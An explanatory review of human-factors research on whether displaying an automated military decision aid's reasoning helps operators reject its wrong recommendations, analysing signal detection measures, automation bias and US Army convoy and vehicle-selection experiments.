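# Does Showing an Automated Agent's Reasoning Help Operators Catch Its Wrong Recommendations?

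## The operator's choice and how error-catching is scored

Military decision aids are automated systems that recommend a plan, a route or a vehicle to a human operator, who accepts or rejects the recommendation. The recommendations are usually right, but part of the operator's job is to catch the wrong ones. Designers have tried to make this easier by having the aid (or agent) display its reasoning, a property they call transparency. Researchers test whether transparency helps by giving people a long series of small decisions, with the agent's mistakes scripted in advance.

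In one such decision, from an experiment by Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023) in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, the operator must choose a vehicle to send to a search area. The agent recommends a ground vehicle as Plan A and lists an aerial vehicle as Plan B. For this mission, fuel consumption and the risk of discovery each carry 40% of the weight, and travel time carries 20%. Hazards on the map, such as thunderstorms, change the figures for any vehicle whose path crosses them. The agent sometimes leaves a hazard out of its calculation or gets the size of its effect wrong. The operator has 60 seconds to accept Plan A or choose Plan B. All the raw figures are on the screen, so an operator with enough time and patience could work out the better plan without the agent.

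A transparent display adds information about the agent to this screen. Most designers grade it on a scale usually called SAT, which Chen, Procci and colleagues proposed for the US Army Research Laboratory in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (2014). Level 1 shows the agent's goals and proposed action, level 2 its reasoning, and level 3 the outcomes it predicts, sometimes with their uncertainty. An interface need not include every level. Chen and colleagues suggest that an operator in a hurry may need only the proposed action and the predicted outcome.

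### Four outcomes

The recommendation is either correct or incorrect, and the operator either accepts or rejects it. That gives four outcomes.

| | Operator accepts | Operator rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation is correct | Hit (proper use) | Disuse |
| Recommendation is incorrect | Misuse | Correct rejection |

"Hit" and "correct rejection" come from signal detection theory, a framework psychologists use to study decisions made on imperfect evidence. The "signal" here is a correct recommendation, so a hit means accepting a correct recommendation and a correct rejection means rejecting a wrong one. Misuse, or accepting a wrong recommendation, is a false alarm, and disuse, or rejecting a correct one, is a miss.

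Chen and colleagues list a further possibility, in which the operator overrides a wrong plan and substitutes another wrong one. That cannot happen with two vehicles, because rejecting the worse one leaves only the better one. But with only two options, an operator who rejects Plan A on a hunch gets the same credit as one who noticed the missing thunderstorm. Gegoff and colleagues partly addressed this by also asking operators whether the agent's information was accurate and counting a hit only when both answers were right. Their scoring is stricter than that of most other experiments.

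Each row of the table has its own denominator. The hit rate is the share of correct recommendations that the operator accepts, and the disuse rate is the rest. The correct rejection rate is the share of incorrect recommendations that the operator rejects, and the misuse rate is the rest. The two rates in each row add up to 100%, so either one determines the other, and papers differ in which they report. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, a study of undersea threat detection, reports misuse and disuse as percentages, so its correct rejection rate is 100% minus its misuse rate.

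Chen and colleagues wanted transparent interfaces to help operators use the agent when it is right and override it when it is wrong. Trust should fall when the operator can see that the agent is unreliable, so the researchers did not expect transparency to raise trust across the board.

### Why accuracy can rise when no more errors are caught

Overall accuracy, the share of all decisions that turn out right, mixes the two rows. If *r* is the agent's reliability, meaning the share of its recommendations that are correct, then

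accuracy = *r* × (hit rate) + (1 − *r*) × (correct rejection rate).

When an agent is right 75% of the time, the hit rate counts three times as much as the correct rejection rate toward overall accuracy. An operator who accepts every recommendation scores 75% without catching any of the agent's errors.

The following example is illustrative, with invented figures. An agent makes 200 recommendations, of which 150 are correct and 50 are wrong.

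| Illustrative example | Basic display | Transparent display |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Correct rejection rate | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Good plans wrongly rejected (disuse) | 30 | 15 |
| Bad plans accepted (misuse) | 15 | 15 |
| Right decisions out of 200 | 155 | 170 |

Accuracy rises from 77.5% to 85% with the transparent display. That is a real benefit, because rejecting a good plan sends the worse vehicle, just as accepting a bad one does. In this example, though, the operator catches 35 of the 50 errors with either display, so the accuracy figure alone could easily mislead readers into thinking that the transparent display helped the operator catch more of the agent's mistakes.

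The agent working alone would get 150 missions right. An operator with the basic display adds five to that total, by catching 35 errors but rejecting 30 good plans. An operator with the transparent display adds 20, and the whole improvement comes from rejecting fewer good plans. Whether the operator improves on the agent depends heavily on the agent's reliability. If the agent were right 95% of the time, an operator with the transparent display and the same rates of catching errors and rejecting good plans would make 178 right decisions, compared with 190 for the agent alone.

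A pattern close to the invented one appears in real data. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) had students complete 200 vehicle-selection missions each, half with a low-transparency display and half with a high one, and 25% of the advice was wrong. Among those who saw no rating of the agent's confidence, the hit rate rose from 0.85 to 0.91 with high transparency. The correct rejection rate went from 0.72 to 0.73, and the statistical test showed no effect of transparency on it. The title is fair, since sensitivity (defined below) and hits both improved, but it doesn't mean that operators caught more mistakes. Gegoff and colleagues likewise describe "more accurate automation use" with higher transparency, based on a hit rate that rose from 0.88 to 0.94, while correct rejections did not differ.

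"Performance" is an even broader term. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, a 2022 review, uses it to cover response accuracy, response time, event detection, goal achievement and operators' ratings of their own work. A display could improve several of these without reducing the number of bad plans operators accept.

### Sensitivity and response bias

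Many of the experiments also report two measures from signal detection theory. Sensitivity, or d′ ("d-prime"), measures how well the operator tells correct advice from incorrect advice. Response bias, or c, measures the operator's general tendency to agree or disagree with the advice.

The theory assumes that every recommendation gives the operator an impression of how good it is. Correct recommendations look better on average than wrong ones, but impressions vary and the two groups overlap. The operator accepts a recommendation when the impression exceeds a threshold. Sensitivity is the distance between the two groups' averages, and bias is how far the threshold is from the neutral point between them. An operator with a lower threshold accepts more recommendations, both correct and wrong.

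Let H be the hit rate and F the rate of accepting incorrect advice, which is 1 minus the correct rejection rate. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give formulas equivalent to these:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Half the curve lies below the middle, so z(0.50) is 0. About 84% lies below the point one standard deviation up, so z(0.84) is roughly 1, and z(0.16) is roughly −1. A d′ of zero means the operator cannot tell good advice from bad. A negative c means the operator leans towards agreeing.

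In the illustrative example, F is 0.30 with both displays, and z(0.30) is −0.52. With the basic display, z(H) is 0.84, which gives a d′ of 1.37 and a c of −0.16. With the transparent display, z(H) is 1.28, d′ rises to 1.81 and c falls to −0.38. An experimenter would correctly report that transparency improved sensitivity and increased the bias towards agreement, but both results come from the same 15 good plans that the operator no longer rejects.

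Researchers use these measures because accuracy mixes discrimination with willingness to say yes. Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, compares two people taking a memory test. One has a hit rate of 0.84 and a false alarm rate of 0.16, and gets 84% right. The other says yes far more freely, with rates of 0.98 and 0.50, and gets 74% right. Both have a d′ of 2.0. A psychologist studying memory wants to measure d′ with the bias removed, but the bias matters to someone who wants to know how many bad plans get through. If saying yes means approving a plan, an operator with the second person's rates would approve half of the bad ones.

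The two formulas can be rearranged to recover the number of interest:

z(correct rejection rate) = d′/2 + c

So the correct rejection rate rises only if half the gain in d′ is larger than the drop in c. In the example, d′ rises by 0.44 and c drops by 0.22, so the rate stays the same. The rate also barely changed for the students in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* who saw no confidence ratings. Their average d′ rose from 1.79 to 2.18 and their average c fell from −0.23 to −0.40. Half the gain in d′ was about 0.20 and the drop in c was 0.17, so nearly all of the improvement in sensitivity came from hits.

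Sensitivity can improve even while error-catching gets worse. Suppose a display raised the hit rate from 0.80 to 0.94 and lowered the correct rejection rate from 0.70 to 0.50. Then d′ would rise from 1.37 to 1.55 and accuracy from 77.5% to 83%, but the operator would catch 25 of the 50 errors instead of 35. This happens partly because of the shape of the bell curve, which makes a small change in a proportion produce a large change in z near the top of the scale. Going from 0.90 to 0.95 adds 0.36 to z, while going from 0.50 to 0.55 adds only 0.13. Hit rates in these experiments tend to be near the top, so modest gains in hits produce sizeable gains in d′.

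Stanislaw and Todorov point out that d′ is independent of bias only if the two groups of impressions are both normally distributed and equally spread out. Researchers cannot check these assumptions from accept-or-reject data alone, and the assumption of equal spread is often doubtful. If the spreads differ, d′ will shift when the operator merely becomes more willing to agree. A change in d′ therefore needs careful interpretation when a display also changes the operator's willingness to agree.

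The correct rejection rate is not sufficient by itself. An operator who rejected every recommendation would catch every error but would also reject every correct recommendation, so the hit rate has to be considered too.

The correct rejection rate is also the harder of the two to measure, because most of these experiments include fewer wrong recommendations than correct ones. If an operator sees 50 wrong recommendations, one extra mistake changes the rate by 2 percentage points. *Transparent systems, opaque results*, a 2025 study of an aid that recommended manoeuvres to the left or right, had eight, so one mistake changed the rate by 12.5 points. Its participants followed the wrong recommendations 60.6% of the time with the transparent display and 51.3% without it. The difference was not statistically significant, but with so few error trials, that is weak evidence that the display did no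 harm.

Small counts distort d′ too. A rate of exactly 0 or 1 has no finite z, and the usual remedy, according to Stanislaw and Todorov, is to replace a perfect score on *n* trials with (*n* − 0.5)/*n*. An operator who catches all eight of eight errors is then scored at 0.94, and one who catches all 50 of 50 is scored at 0.99. That difference alone adds about 0.8 to the second operator's d′.

The distinction between hits and correct rejections matters because transparency may affect them differently. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) pooled six vehicle-selection experiments and found that higher transparency improved hits and sensitivity but not correct rejections. However, the 2022 review describes a study in which correct acceptances and correct rejections both improved. The question is whether, and under what conditions, transparency changes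 the correct rejection rate.

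## Theory: why shown reasoning could expose an error or make it more believable

How showing the agent's reasoning affects the correct rejection rate depends on whether operators check that reasoning. An operator who compares it with the map may find the mistake, but one who only reads it may become more confident in a bad plan.

### How a display can expose an error

In the vehicle mission described earlier, fuel consumption and the risk of discovery carry equal weight. Suppose the ground vehicle uses less fuel and the aerial vehicle is harder to discover, so the choice depends on travel time. The ground vehicle would take 30 minutes on a clear path, but a thunderstorm adds 14, for a total of 44. The aerial vehicle takes 42 minutes, so it is the better choice. But the agent adds only 10 minutes for the storm, calculates a total of 40 and recommends the ground vehicle.

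An operator who sees only the recommendation has to work all of this out from the map. Gegoff and colleagues compared two displays that showed more. The medium-transparency display had a bar for each vehicle showing the agent's final figure, which would be 40 here, so the operator still had to add 30 and 14 to find the mistake. The high-transparency display also showed the starting figure, the amount the agent had added and a hazard symbol above the bar. The operator could then compare the agent's 10 with the 14 on the map. If the agent had ignored the storm, there would be no symbol above the bar.

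After noticing the mismatch and correcting the figure, the operator still has to check whether the correction changes which vehicle is faster. If the aerial vehicle took 50 minutes, the ground vehicle would be faster at either 40 or 44, and Plan A would still be right. Tatasciore and colleagues included harmless errors like this one so that participants would not choose Plan B as soon as they noticed anything wrong.

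The comparison need not involve numbers. In *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017), people supervised a convoy of three vehicles while an agent called RoboLeader suggested route changes. Icons on the map marked possible hazards, and messages from command reported whether a hazard was real or had cleared. If the agent recommends a detour because of fog, and command has just reported that the fog has lifted, the operator has good grounds to reject the detour. Without the agent's reason, the operator would have to guess which hazard the detour was meant to avoid.

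Wright and colleagues also hoped that showing the agent's reasoning would keep operators involved. As automation takes over more of a job, the person supervising it loses track of the situation, which is known as being "out of the loop". Operators who know neither the agent's reasons nor the state of the route can contribute little to the decision and have little reason to try.

In *Trust in automation*, a review of research on why people rely on machines, Lee and See (2004) argue that trust should change as the automation's capability changes from moment to moment. An operator who knows only the agent's track record has to trust every recommendation equally, but one who can also see its reasoning can trust the agent on one mission and doubt it on the next.

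To check an agent's reasoning, operators need information that does not come from the agent. The vehicle task provides it, but in the first of Wright and colleagues' two experiments, operators learned only about hazards on their current route. They could check the agent's reason for leaving that route, but not whether the detour was safer. Wright and colleagues point out that operators who seem to rely too much on the agent may sometimes be recognising that they know too little to overrule it.

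The operator also needs time and skill. In the vehicle task, for example, participants had to learn which hazards to ignore. Extra reasoning takes time to absorb. Wright and colleagues predicted that showing the agent's reason would reduce wrong acceptances, but that also showing when the agent received its information would overload operators and increase wrong acceptances again. The operator needs a motive to check the recommendation too, because accepting it is always easier.

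### How the same display can make an error believable

Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. They argue that operators tend to trust automation when its algorithms are understandable and seem suited to the task. Showing the agent's reasoning can give that impression even when the calculation on the screen is wrong. In the storm example, the agent looks competent because it has considered the right hazard and applied it to the right vehicle.

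Some of the evidence that Lee and See review concerns appearance alone. In an online survey of more than 1,400 people, the credibility of websites depended heavily on features such as a physical address and photographs of the organisation. Pilots were more inclined to follow an aid's advice blindly when it came with detailed pictures. Lee and See conclude that concrete, consistent and clearly organised details tend to raise trust. A neat bar graph with hazard symbols and worked sums has the same qualities, although military decision aids are very different from websites, so the pilot study is the closer parallel.

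Operators may also rely on the agent's advice instead of searching for information themselves. The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka called this automation bias. Tatasciore and colleagues quote a definition in which people use the aid's output "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". They link the bias to the idea that people are "cognitive misers", who avoid mental effort when they can and often accept automated advice even when evidence against it is available.

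Shown reasoning could make this worse because reading it feels like checking the recommendation. In the storm example, the agent adds 30 + 10 to get 40, which is less than 42, so its recommendation follows from the figures on the display. An operator who goes through the steps will find nothing wrong unless they also look at the map.

In Lee and See's model, a person's feelings of trust also influence which information they select and how they interpret it. These feelings affect analysis more than analysis affects them. An operator who already trusts the agent may therefore look for confirmation in its table and find it, because the table labels the recommended vehicle "Better" on most of what matters.

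Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025), in *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, trace part of the problem to the recommendation itself. Operators who already have an answer may see less value in working through the information beside it. The paper also cites a computational model of automation use in which people inhibit decisions that disagree with the advice. If this is right, operators might examine the same information more closely without a recommendation.

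Complacency, a closely related idea, usually refers to checking automation too little. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) associates it with situations where manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. Researchers had mostly treated complacency and automation bias separately, but Parasuraman and Manzey proposed a single model for both, based on attention. The two are hard to tell apart from an accept-or-reject decision. For example, a convoy operator who accepts a bad route while watching the camera feeds may have relied on the agent's advice or may never have got round to checking it.

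Lee and See give the example of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its automated navigation system malfunctioned and the crew did not intervene. Evidence is mixed on whether complacent people are to blame for such cases. In one study that Lee and See describe, people who scored high on a complacency questionnaire detected 53.4% of the failures of an automated system with constant reliability, while low scorers detected 18.7%.

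### When checking is worth the trouble

Supervisory monitoring theory offers a way to combine the two arguments. It starts from the fact that a person in charge of several displays cannot watch them all at once. In work that began in the 1950s, John Senders modelled how often someone needs to look at an instrument, given how quickly its reading changes. Later models, including those of Christopher Wickens and his colleagues, also account for the information's value, the effort needed to get it and how strongly it stands out. The general idea is that people look where the expected value of looking outweighs the effort.

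The following inequality is a simplification of that idea, and the numbers are invented. Assume that the operator accepts any recommendation they do not check. Checking then pays when

p × d × m > k

Here p is the error rate the operator believes the agent has, d is the chance that a check finds an error, m is the loss from a missed error, and k is the time and attention a check takes, expressed in the same units as m. Let d be 0.8 and m be 20.

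| Illustrative case | p | p × d × m | k | Does checking pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator believes the agent is right 65% of the time | 0.35 | 5.6 | 3 | Yes |
| Operator believes the agent is right 90% of the time | 0.10 | 1.6 | 3 | No |
| Same belief, but a transparent display makes checking cheaper | 0.10 | 1.6 | 1 | Yes |
| The transparent display also makes the agent seem more reliable | 0.04 | 0.64 | 1 | No |

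A transparent display can therefore undo its own benefit. When k is 3, checking is worthwhile if the operator believes the agent is wrong more than about 19% of the time. Cutting k to 1 lowers that threshold to about 6%, but checking still isn't worthwhile if the display also leads the operator to believe that errors are rarer than that. Transparency could also raise d by making errors easier to spot, or raise k by giving the operator more to read.

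Skipping the check is sometimes the right choice. Suppose 10 of the agent's 100 recommendations are wrong. When k is 3, checking all of them takes 300 units and catches eight errors, which saves 160. The operator does better by never checking, even though all 10 errors get through. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki made a similar point about complacency, arguing that missed failures do not prove that someone monitored too little, because even an ideal monitor will miss some. When k is 1, checking everything takes 100 units and still saves 160. An operator who skips it because they think the error rate is 4% has misjudged the agent and is worse off by 60.

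If operators are correctly weighing the effort of checking against the consequences of missing an error, telling them to trust the agent less will only waste their time. The designer would have to make checking easier, or the commander would have to make missed errors matter more to the operator. If operators instead underestimate the agent's error rate, the display should not make the agent look more competent.

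Not every model implies that people should check reliable automation less. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* assigned penalties to monitoring in a flight simulation with one automated task, and the best strategy was the same whatever the automation's reliability. By that standard, people in earlier experiments who used constant, highly reliable automation had monitored it inefficiently. The inequality can give a similar answer when checking takes little effort. At a k of 1, checking is worthwhile for both the agent that is wrong 35% of the time and the one that is wrong 10% of the time.

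Operators also have to learn p from experience, and what they learn depends on how much they check. Lee and See describe a loop in which people monitor trusted automation less, so their trust can keep growing despite occasional faults. In the vehicle experiments, participants find out after each mission whether the agent was right, which interrupts this loop. Operators in the field may never hear about some of the errors they let through. Laboratory studies with feedback could therefore understate how far p falls over time.

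### What the two arguments predict

Under both arguments, transparency should raise the hit rate. When the recommendation is correct, an operator who checks the display against the map will find that they agree and accept the recommendation. An operator who is merely impressed by the display will accept it too. The arguments differ only over wrong recommendations, where exposing the error should raise the correct rejection rate and false credibility should lower it. If both effects occur, the average rate may hardly change, so finding no overall change would not show that the display had no influence.

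Decision times are ambiguous for the same reason. Shorter times could mean that operators deliberated less, which is why Wright and colleagues treated them as a sign of complacency, but they could also mean that the display made checking easier and therefore faster.

Higher reliability should lower p, so operators should check less and catch a smaller share of the errors. Gegoff and colleagues (2023) expected transparency to offset this if operators still did some minimal checking of a reliable agent. This condition matters because making comparisons easier doesn't help operators who have stopped making them. Transparency is more likely to expose errors when the agent is often wrong and operators are already looking for mistakes. Experiments that vary the agent's reliability can test this.

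Time pressure should raise k, because checking takes time from other tasks, and lower d, because a hurried check is less likely to find an error. If d fell to 0.4 in the first row of the table, p × d × m would be 2.8, and checking would no longer be worthwhile even with an agent that is wrong 35% of the time. Competing tasks should have a similar effect. Transparency might be especially useful under these conditions, because a quick comparison may be the only check the operator has time for. But hurried operators may also read only the agent's conclusion, and experiments that vary time pressure and workload are needed to find out which happens. Studies of explanations from AI models raise the same question about the effort verification takes.

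Higher stakes should lead to more checking. For the agent that is wrong 10% of the time, with k at 3, checking becomes worthwhile when m exceeds 37.5. In Tatasciore and colleagues' experiments, participants lost part of a bonus of at most 30 Australian dollars for a wrong choice, and lost more on missions marked high risk. Real operators have much more to lose, so they may check more than students do. High stakes could also make people reject more recommendations without checking them, which would raise correct rejections but lower hits.

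Transparency should help most with errors that create a visible mismatch between the display and something else the operator can see. The operator can compare a wrong number with the map. A missing hazard symbol is easy to confirm once the operator thinks to look for it, but an operator who reads only the display will see nothing wrong. If the map is out of date and the agent has reasoned correctly from it, the display and the map will agree, so the operator could check everything on the screen and accept the wrong plan with more confidence than before.

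## US Army experiments: multi-vehicle planning and convoy routing

Researchers at the US Army Research Laboratory tested whether transparent displays, which show an agent's reasoning, help operators catch a particular kind of mistake. In these cases, the agent reasons sensibly from what it knows, but the operator has since received a report or order that makes the recommendation wrong, giving the operator independent grounds to reject it.

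### Planning for several unmanned vehicles

Some of this work came from IMPACT, a project on software that lets one person direct a mixed group of unmanned vehicles. For each mission, the agent offered a preferred plan and a backup. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, Mercado and colleagues (2016) had each participant complete eight missions at each of three levels of transparency. The preferred plan was wrong in three of every eight missions because it did not account for the commander's intent or for intelligence that the operator had.

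Performance improved as the display showed more information, and participants did not take longer or report a heavier workload. But each person saw only three wrong plans at each display level, so one decision changed that person's correct rejection rate by 33 percentage points.

Stowers and colleagues (2020) continued the work in *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance*. A NATO paper on the research reports a sample of 53 students and a separate significant effect only for hits, so any rise in correct rejections is less certain than the overall improvement.

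A smaller study, which analyzed data from 26 people, varied how the agent framed its communication. People agreed less often with a critical agent when transparency was high, but their performance did not differ.

### The convoy task

Wright and colleagues reported wrong acceptances and wrong rejections separately in their convoy experiments. In the first experiment, 60 people with an average age of 21 supervised three vehicles moving through a simulated city. After about an hour and a half of training, each person completed three missions of roughly 30 minutes. RoboLeader suggested six detours per mission, two of which were wrong, so each person judged 12 right suggestions and six wrong ones in total.

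Participants also watched camera feeds, clicked on possible threats, and answered 18 questions per mission about their surroundings and route. A new message arrived about every 30 seconds, and many were meant for other units, so participants had to pick out the relevant messages from command while doing these other tasks. When RoboLeader suggested a detour, they had 15 seconds to acknowledge it, and the simulation then paused until they decided.

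The experiment had three groups of 20 participants. One group saw only that RoboLeader recommended a change of route. The second also saw the reason, such as a roadblock or dense fog. The third saw the reason and how many hours earlier RoboLeader had received the information.

*Transparency in human-agent teaming and its effect on complacent behavior* (Wright, 2016), the dissertation behind the report, reproduces the messages. In the first mission, command announces that a crowd has dispersed and the sector is clear. RoboLeader then recommends a detour. The second group's message explains that the detour avoids a "Congested Area/Roadblock", and the third group's adds "TOR: 1", meaning that RoboLeader received this report an hour ago.

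The reason added little to what participants could already see. The map showed one relevant hazard icon for each decision, so even the first group could work out what the detour was for, and all three groups received the same messages from command. But the reason named the hazard beside the recommendation, often in words close to those command had used. A participant who read "Comm Dead Zone" only had to remember, or find in the message window, that command had just reported communications restored. Checking this is much easier than recalculating a vehicle's travel time.

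### A short reason helped operators catch errors

The percentages in this table follow from the group averages.

| First experiment | No reason | Reason | Reason and age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong suggestions accepted, out of 6 | 3.25 | 1.14 | 2.65 |
| Correct rejection rate | 46% | 81% | 56% |
| Right suggestions rejected, out of 12 | 0.85 | 1.10 | 0.75 |
| Hit rate | 93% | 91% | 94% |
| Right decisions, out of 18 | 14.1 | 15.7 | 14.7 |

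Participants who saw a reason caught 81% of the errors, compared with 46% for those who did not (p = .001). Each group had only 20 people, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. The published standard errors are consistent with a gain of about 15 to 55 percentage points.

The group given a reason rejected slightly more of the right suggestions, but the difference was not significant, so the improvement did not come from rejecting everything more often. The vehicle-selection experiments found the reverse pattern, with the gain in hits.

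Participants differed widely in how often they accepted wrong suggestions. Of the 20 who were shown no reason, six accepted all six wrong suggestions. Nobody did so in the group shown only a reason, and two people did in the group shown both a reason and the information's age. The six people in the no-reason group account for 36 of its 65 wrong acceptances. The other 14 accepted about two wrong suggestions each, still more than the average of 1.14 in the group shown only a reason. Showing a reason therefore seems to have discouraged people from accepting every suggestion and also helped those who would have rejected some anyway.

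Wright and colleagues describe participants' performance when the agent gave no reason as no better than chance, because that group divided evenly between those who accepted more than half of the wrong suggestions and those who did not. This slightly understates the group's performance. It accepted 93% of the right suggestions and 54% of the wrong ones, so its members could tell right suggestions from wrong ones to some extent.

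Participants also had little to lose by accepting. The experimenters told them that the proposed detour was at least as safe as the original route, and paid them by the hour or in course credit. The loss from a missed error (m in the earlier inequality) was therefore small, and taking every detour was arguably sensible. A real convoy loses time and fuel on a needless detour, so its operator might check more carefully even without a reason on the screen.

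Participants who saw only a reason caught the most errors but gave RoboLeader the lowest trust ratings. On a questionnaire scored from 12 to 84, they averaged 54.4, compared with 58.6 for the group that saw no reason and 61.6 for the group that saw both the reason and the age. Only the difference between the two groups that saw reasons was significant. These results are a problem for designers who use trust ratings to judge whether a transparent display works.

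### Why did the age of the information hurt?

Adding the age of the information removed most of the benefit. The correct rejection rate fell from 81% to 56% (p = .016), and the remaining advantage over the group that was given no reason could easily have been due to chance.

Wright and colleagues blame ambiguity. Participants knew what the number meant, but nobody had told them how to use it, such as whether a sniper report was still valid after one hour or after three. The researchers argue that participants who were unsure deferred to the agent, and they call this complacency.

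The Army's own summary, *Humans and Autonomy* (Barnes, Chen and Hill, 2017), describes the additional information as "superfluous" rather than ambiguous and concludes that it hurt performance. A designer would remove superfluous details, but might keep ambiguous ones and train operators to interpret them. "Performance" is also too broad, because the clear loss was in catching errors, and the total number of right decisions did not differ significantly between the two groups given reasons.

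There are several ways to test the complacency explanation against the data. Wright and colleagues expected complacent participants to decide quickly. On wrong suggestions, average decision times were 7.6 seconds without a reason, 7.2 with one and 7.9 with the age as well, and the differences were not significant. (An earlier table in the same report gives averages of 3 to 4 seconds, but these do not fit its separate figures for correct rejections and wrong acceptances, which range from about 6 to 8 seconds.)

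The times for wrong acceptances alone fit the explanation even less well. They averaged 8.0 seconds without a reason, 6.1 with a reason, and 7.9 with a reason and the age of the information. If shorter times indicate complacency, the group shown only a reason would look the most complacent, although it caught the most errors. The 6.1-second average deserves little weight either way because it comes from only 11 people; the other nine in that group accepted no wrong suggestions. Still, these times don't support the idea that seeing the information's age made people hurry.

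Other results fit the researchers' account better. Participants who saw the age as well as a reason reported less time pressure and frustration than those who saw only a reason, and they answered more questions about their surroundings correctly. Wright and colleagues suggest that these participants had shifted their attention away from the route decisions. If so, they might also have spotted more threats in the camera feeds, but all three groups found about 45.

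A more basic problem is that Wright and colleagues defined complacent behaviour as accepting wrong suggestions, so any display that leads people to accept more of them counts as increasing complacency, whatever participants were thinking. The researchers tracked eye movements but analysed them as signs of mental workload. Analysing whether participants looked at command's messages before accepting would have been more informative, because it could distinguish people who skipped the check from those who made it and reached the wrong conclusion.

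The message scripts offer another possible explanation. Of the 18 suggestions in the first experiment, 15 had the same age, one hour, so operators could do little to tell good suggestions from bad ones by age. Wright does not mark which suggestions were wrong, but four follow a message from command clearing the same type of hazard. Three of those have an age of one hour, and the fourth has an age of three hours.

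An operator who thought it through would realise that command's message was newer than RoboLeader's information and would reject the detour. But "1" was also the lowest number that appeared, so it could easily have made the hazard look current. If so, the detail gave operators false reassurance, which is close to the argument that concrete details make a wrong recommendation more believable. This would also explain why trust was higher in this group.

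The experiment does not show which of these explanations is correct. A better test would vary the age widely and make it informative, so that older reports were wrong more often. It would also train some participants to compare the age with the time of command's latest message. If training restored the rate of correct rejections, ambiguity would be the more likely cause. If participants rejected old reports and accepted recent ones, they probably treated the age as a sign of credibility.

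### When operators could see hazards on both routes

In the second experiment, Wright and colleagues gave another 60 people a map that showed hazards on both routes, instead of only the original route. For participants who saw reasons, RoboLeader now listed all the hazards and whether it gave each one high, medium or low weight. In a typical message, it gave a possible bomb high weight, a sniper medium and fog low, then recommended a detour to avoid the bomb. The third group again also saw how old each report was.

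| Second experiment | No reason | Reason | Reason and age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong suggestions accepted, out of 6 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.50 |
| Correct rejection rate | 83% | 85% | 75% |
| Right suggestions rejected, out of 12 | 3.75 | 3.80 | 3.10 |
| Hit rate | 69% | 68% | 74% |
| Right decisions, out of 18 | 13.2 | 13.3 | 13.4 |

This time, showing the reason made almost no difference. Participants who weren't shown a reason already caught 83% of the errors, so a gain as large as the one in the first experiment was impossible. Given the standard errors, the true effect could plausibly be anything from a loss of about 10 percentage points to a gain of about 13.

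Among participants who saw no reason from the agent, those with more information about the detour mostly rejected more suggestions, including good ones. Wrong acceptances fell from 3.25 in the first experiment to about one in the second, but wrong rejections rose from 0.85 to 3.75, and total right decisions fell slightly. These results don't show that information about the detour can replace an explanation from the agent.

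The sensitivity and response bias values below come from applying the earlier formulas to the group averages, so they only approximate the averages of individual scores.

| | No reason | Reason | Reason and age |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, d′ | 1.4 | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| First experiment, c | −0.8 | −0.2 | −0.7 |
| Second experiment, d′ | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Second experiment, c | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.0 |

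When the agent gave no reason, participants in the two experiments were about equally good at telling right suggestions from wrong ones, but they leaned strongly towards agreeing in the first experiment and slightly towards disagreeing in the second. In the first experiment, giving a reason made participants better at telling right suggestions from wrong ones and reduced their lean towards agreeing.

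Wright and colleagues see the same problem and advise caution in interpreting the comparison between the experiments. Participants in the second experiment had one piece of information about the original route and two about the detour, both of which were hazards. Earlier research on choice suggests that people deciding whether to reject an option look for reasons to reject it. The second experiment also added RoboLeader's weights, so more than one thing had changed. The researchers consider the low number of wrong acceptances uninformative by itself.

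Participants whose explanation included the weights showed the same tendency to reject, turning down just as many good detours as participants without that explanation. The weights could have helped, because in the scripts RoboLeader always gives the hazard on the original route a high weight and the hazards on the detour lower ones. A participant who saw one icon on the original route and two on the detour could learn from the message that the single hazard was the serious one. Participants may not have accepted RoboLeader's weights, or they may have found three hazards too much to combine.

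Decision times give some support to the second possibility. Participants in the second experiment took 3.5 to 4.4 seconds longer over wrong suggestions than those in the first. Those who saw a reason averaged 14.4 seconds when they accepted a wrong suggestion and 11.3 seconds when they rejected one. Wright and colleagues interpret the longer times as a sign of honest errors of judgement. But the difference was not significant, and the participants had more to read as well as more to think about.

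The report again concludes that showing the age of the information encouraged complacency, citing worse performance and shorter decision times. The evidence is thin. Participants who saw the age accepted more wrong suggestions than those who saw only a reason, but the difference was not significant, and they made slightly more right decisions overall. Both groups averaged 12.5 seconds per decision, and participants who saw the age were faster only when they decided incorrectly.

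Still, in both experiments, participants who saw the age of the information accepted more of the wrong suggestions and rejected fewer of the right ones than participants who saw only a reason. In the second experiment, the hazard on the original route usually had the most recent report, while reports about the detour were often two to six hours old, so anyone who discounted old reports would have found the detour more attractive. This pattern is consistent with participants using the age as evidence, but also with them simply deferring to the agent.

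Wright and colleagues also examined who was most likely to miss errors. In the second experiment, participants with lower working memory capacity accepted more wrong suggestions. Those with low scores on a complacency questionnaire caught more errors than high scorers, but only when RoboLeader gave reasons. In contrast, high scorers detected more failures in the study that Lee and See describe, and scores made no difference in the first convoy experiment. The groups were small and uneven, with only five low scorers among the 20 participants who saw a reason but not how old it was, and the researchers tested many such relationships, so these findings are better used to guide further research than to select operators.

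### Errors the operator is equipped to catch

A short reason is well suited to errors like RoboLeader's, because it tells the operator which assumption to compare with the latest news.

In the vehicle-selection task, by contrast, the agent makes a mistake in using a map that the operator can also see, and the operator gets no message from a commander with the right answer. The large benefit in the first convoy experiment may not extend to mistakes of that kind, and it is unlikely to extend to cases where the operator's information is as old as the agent's.

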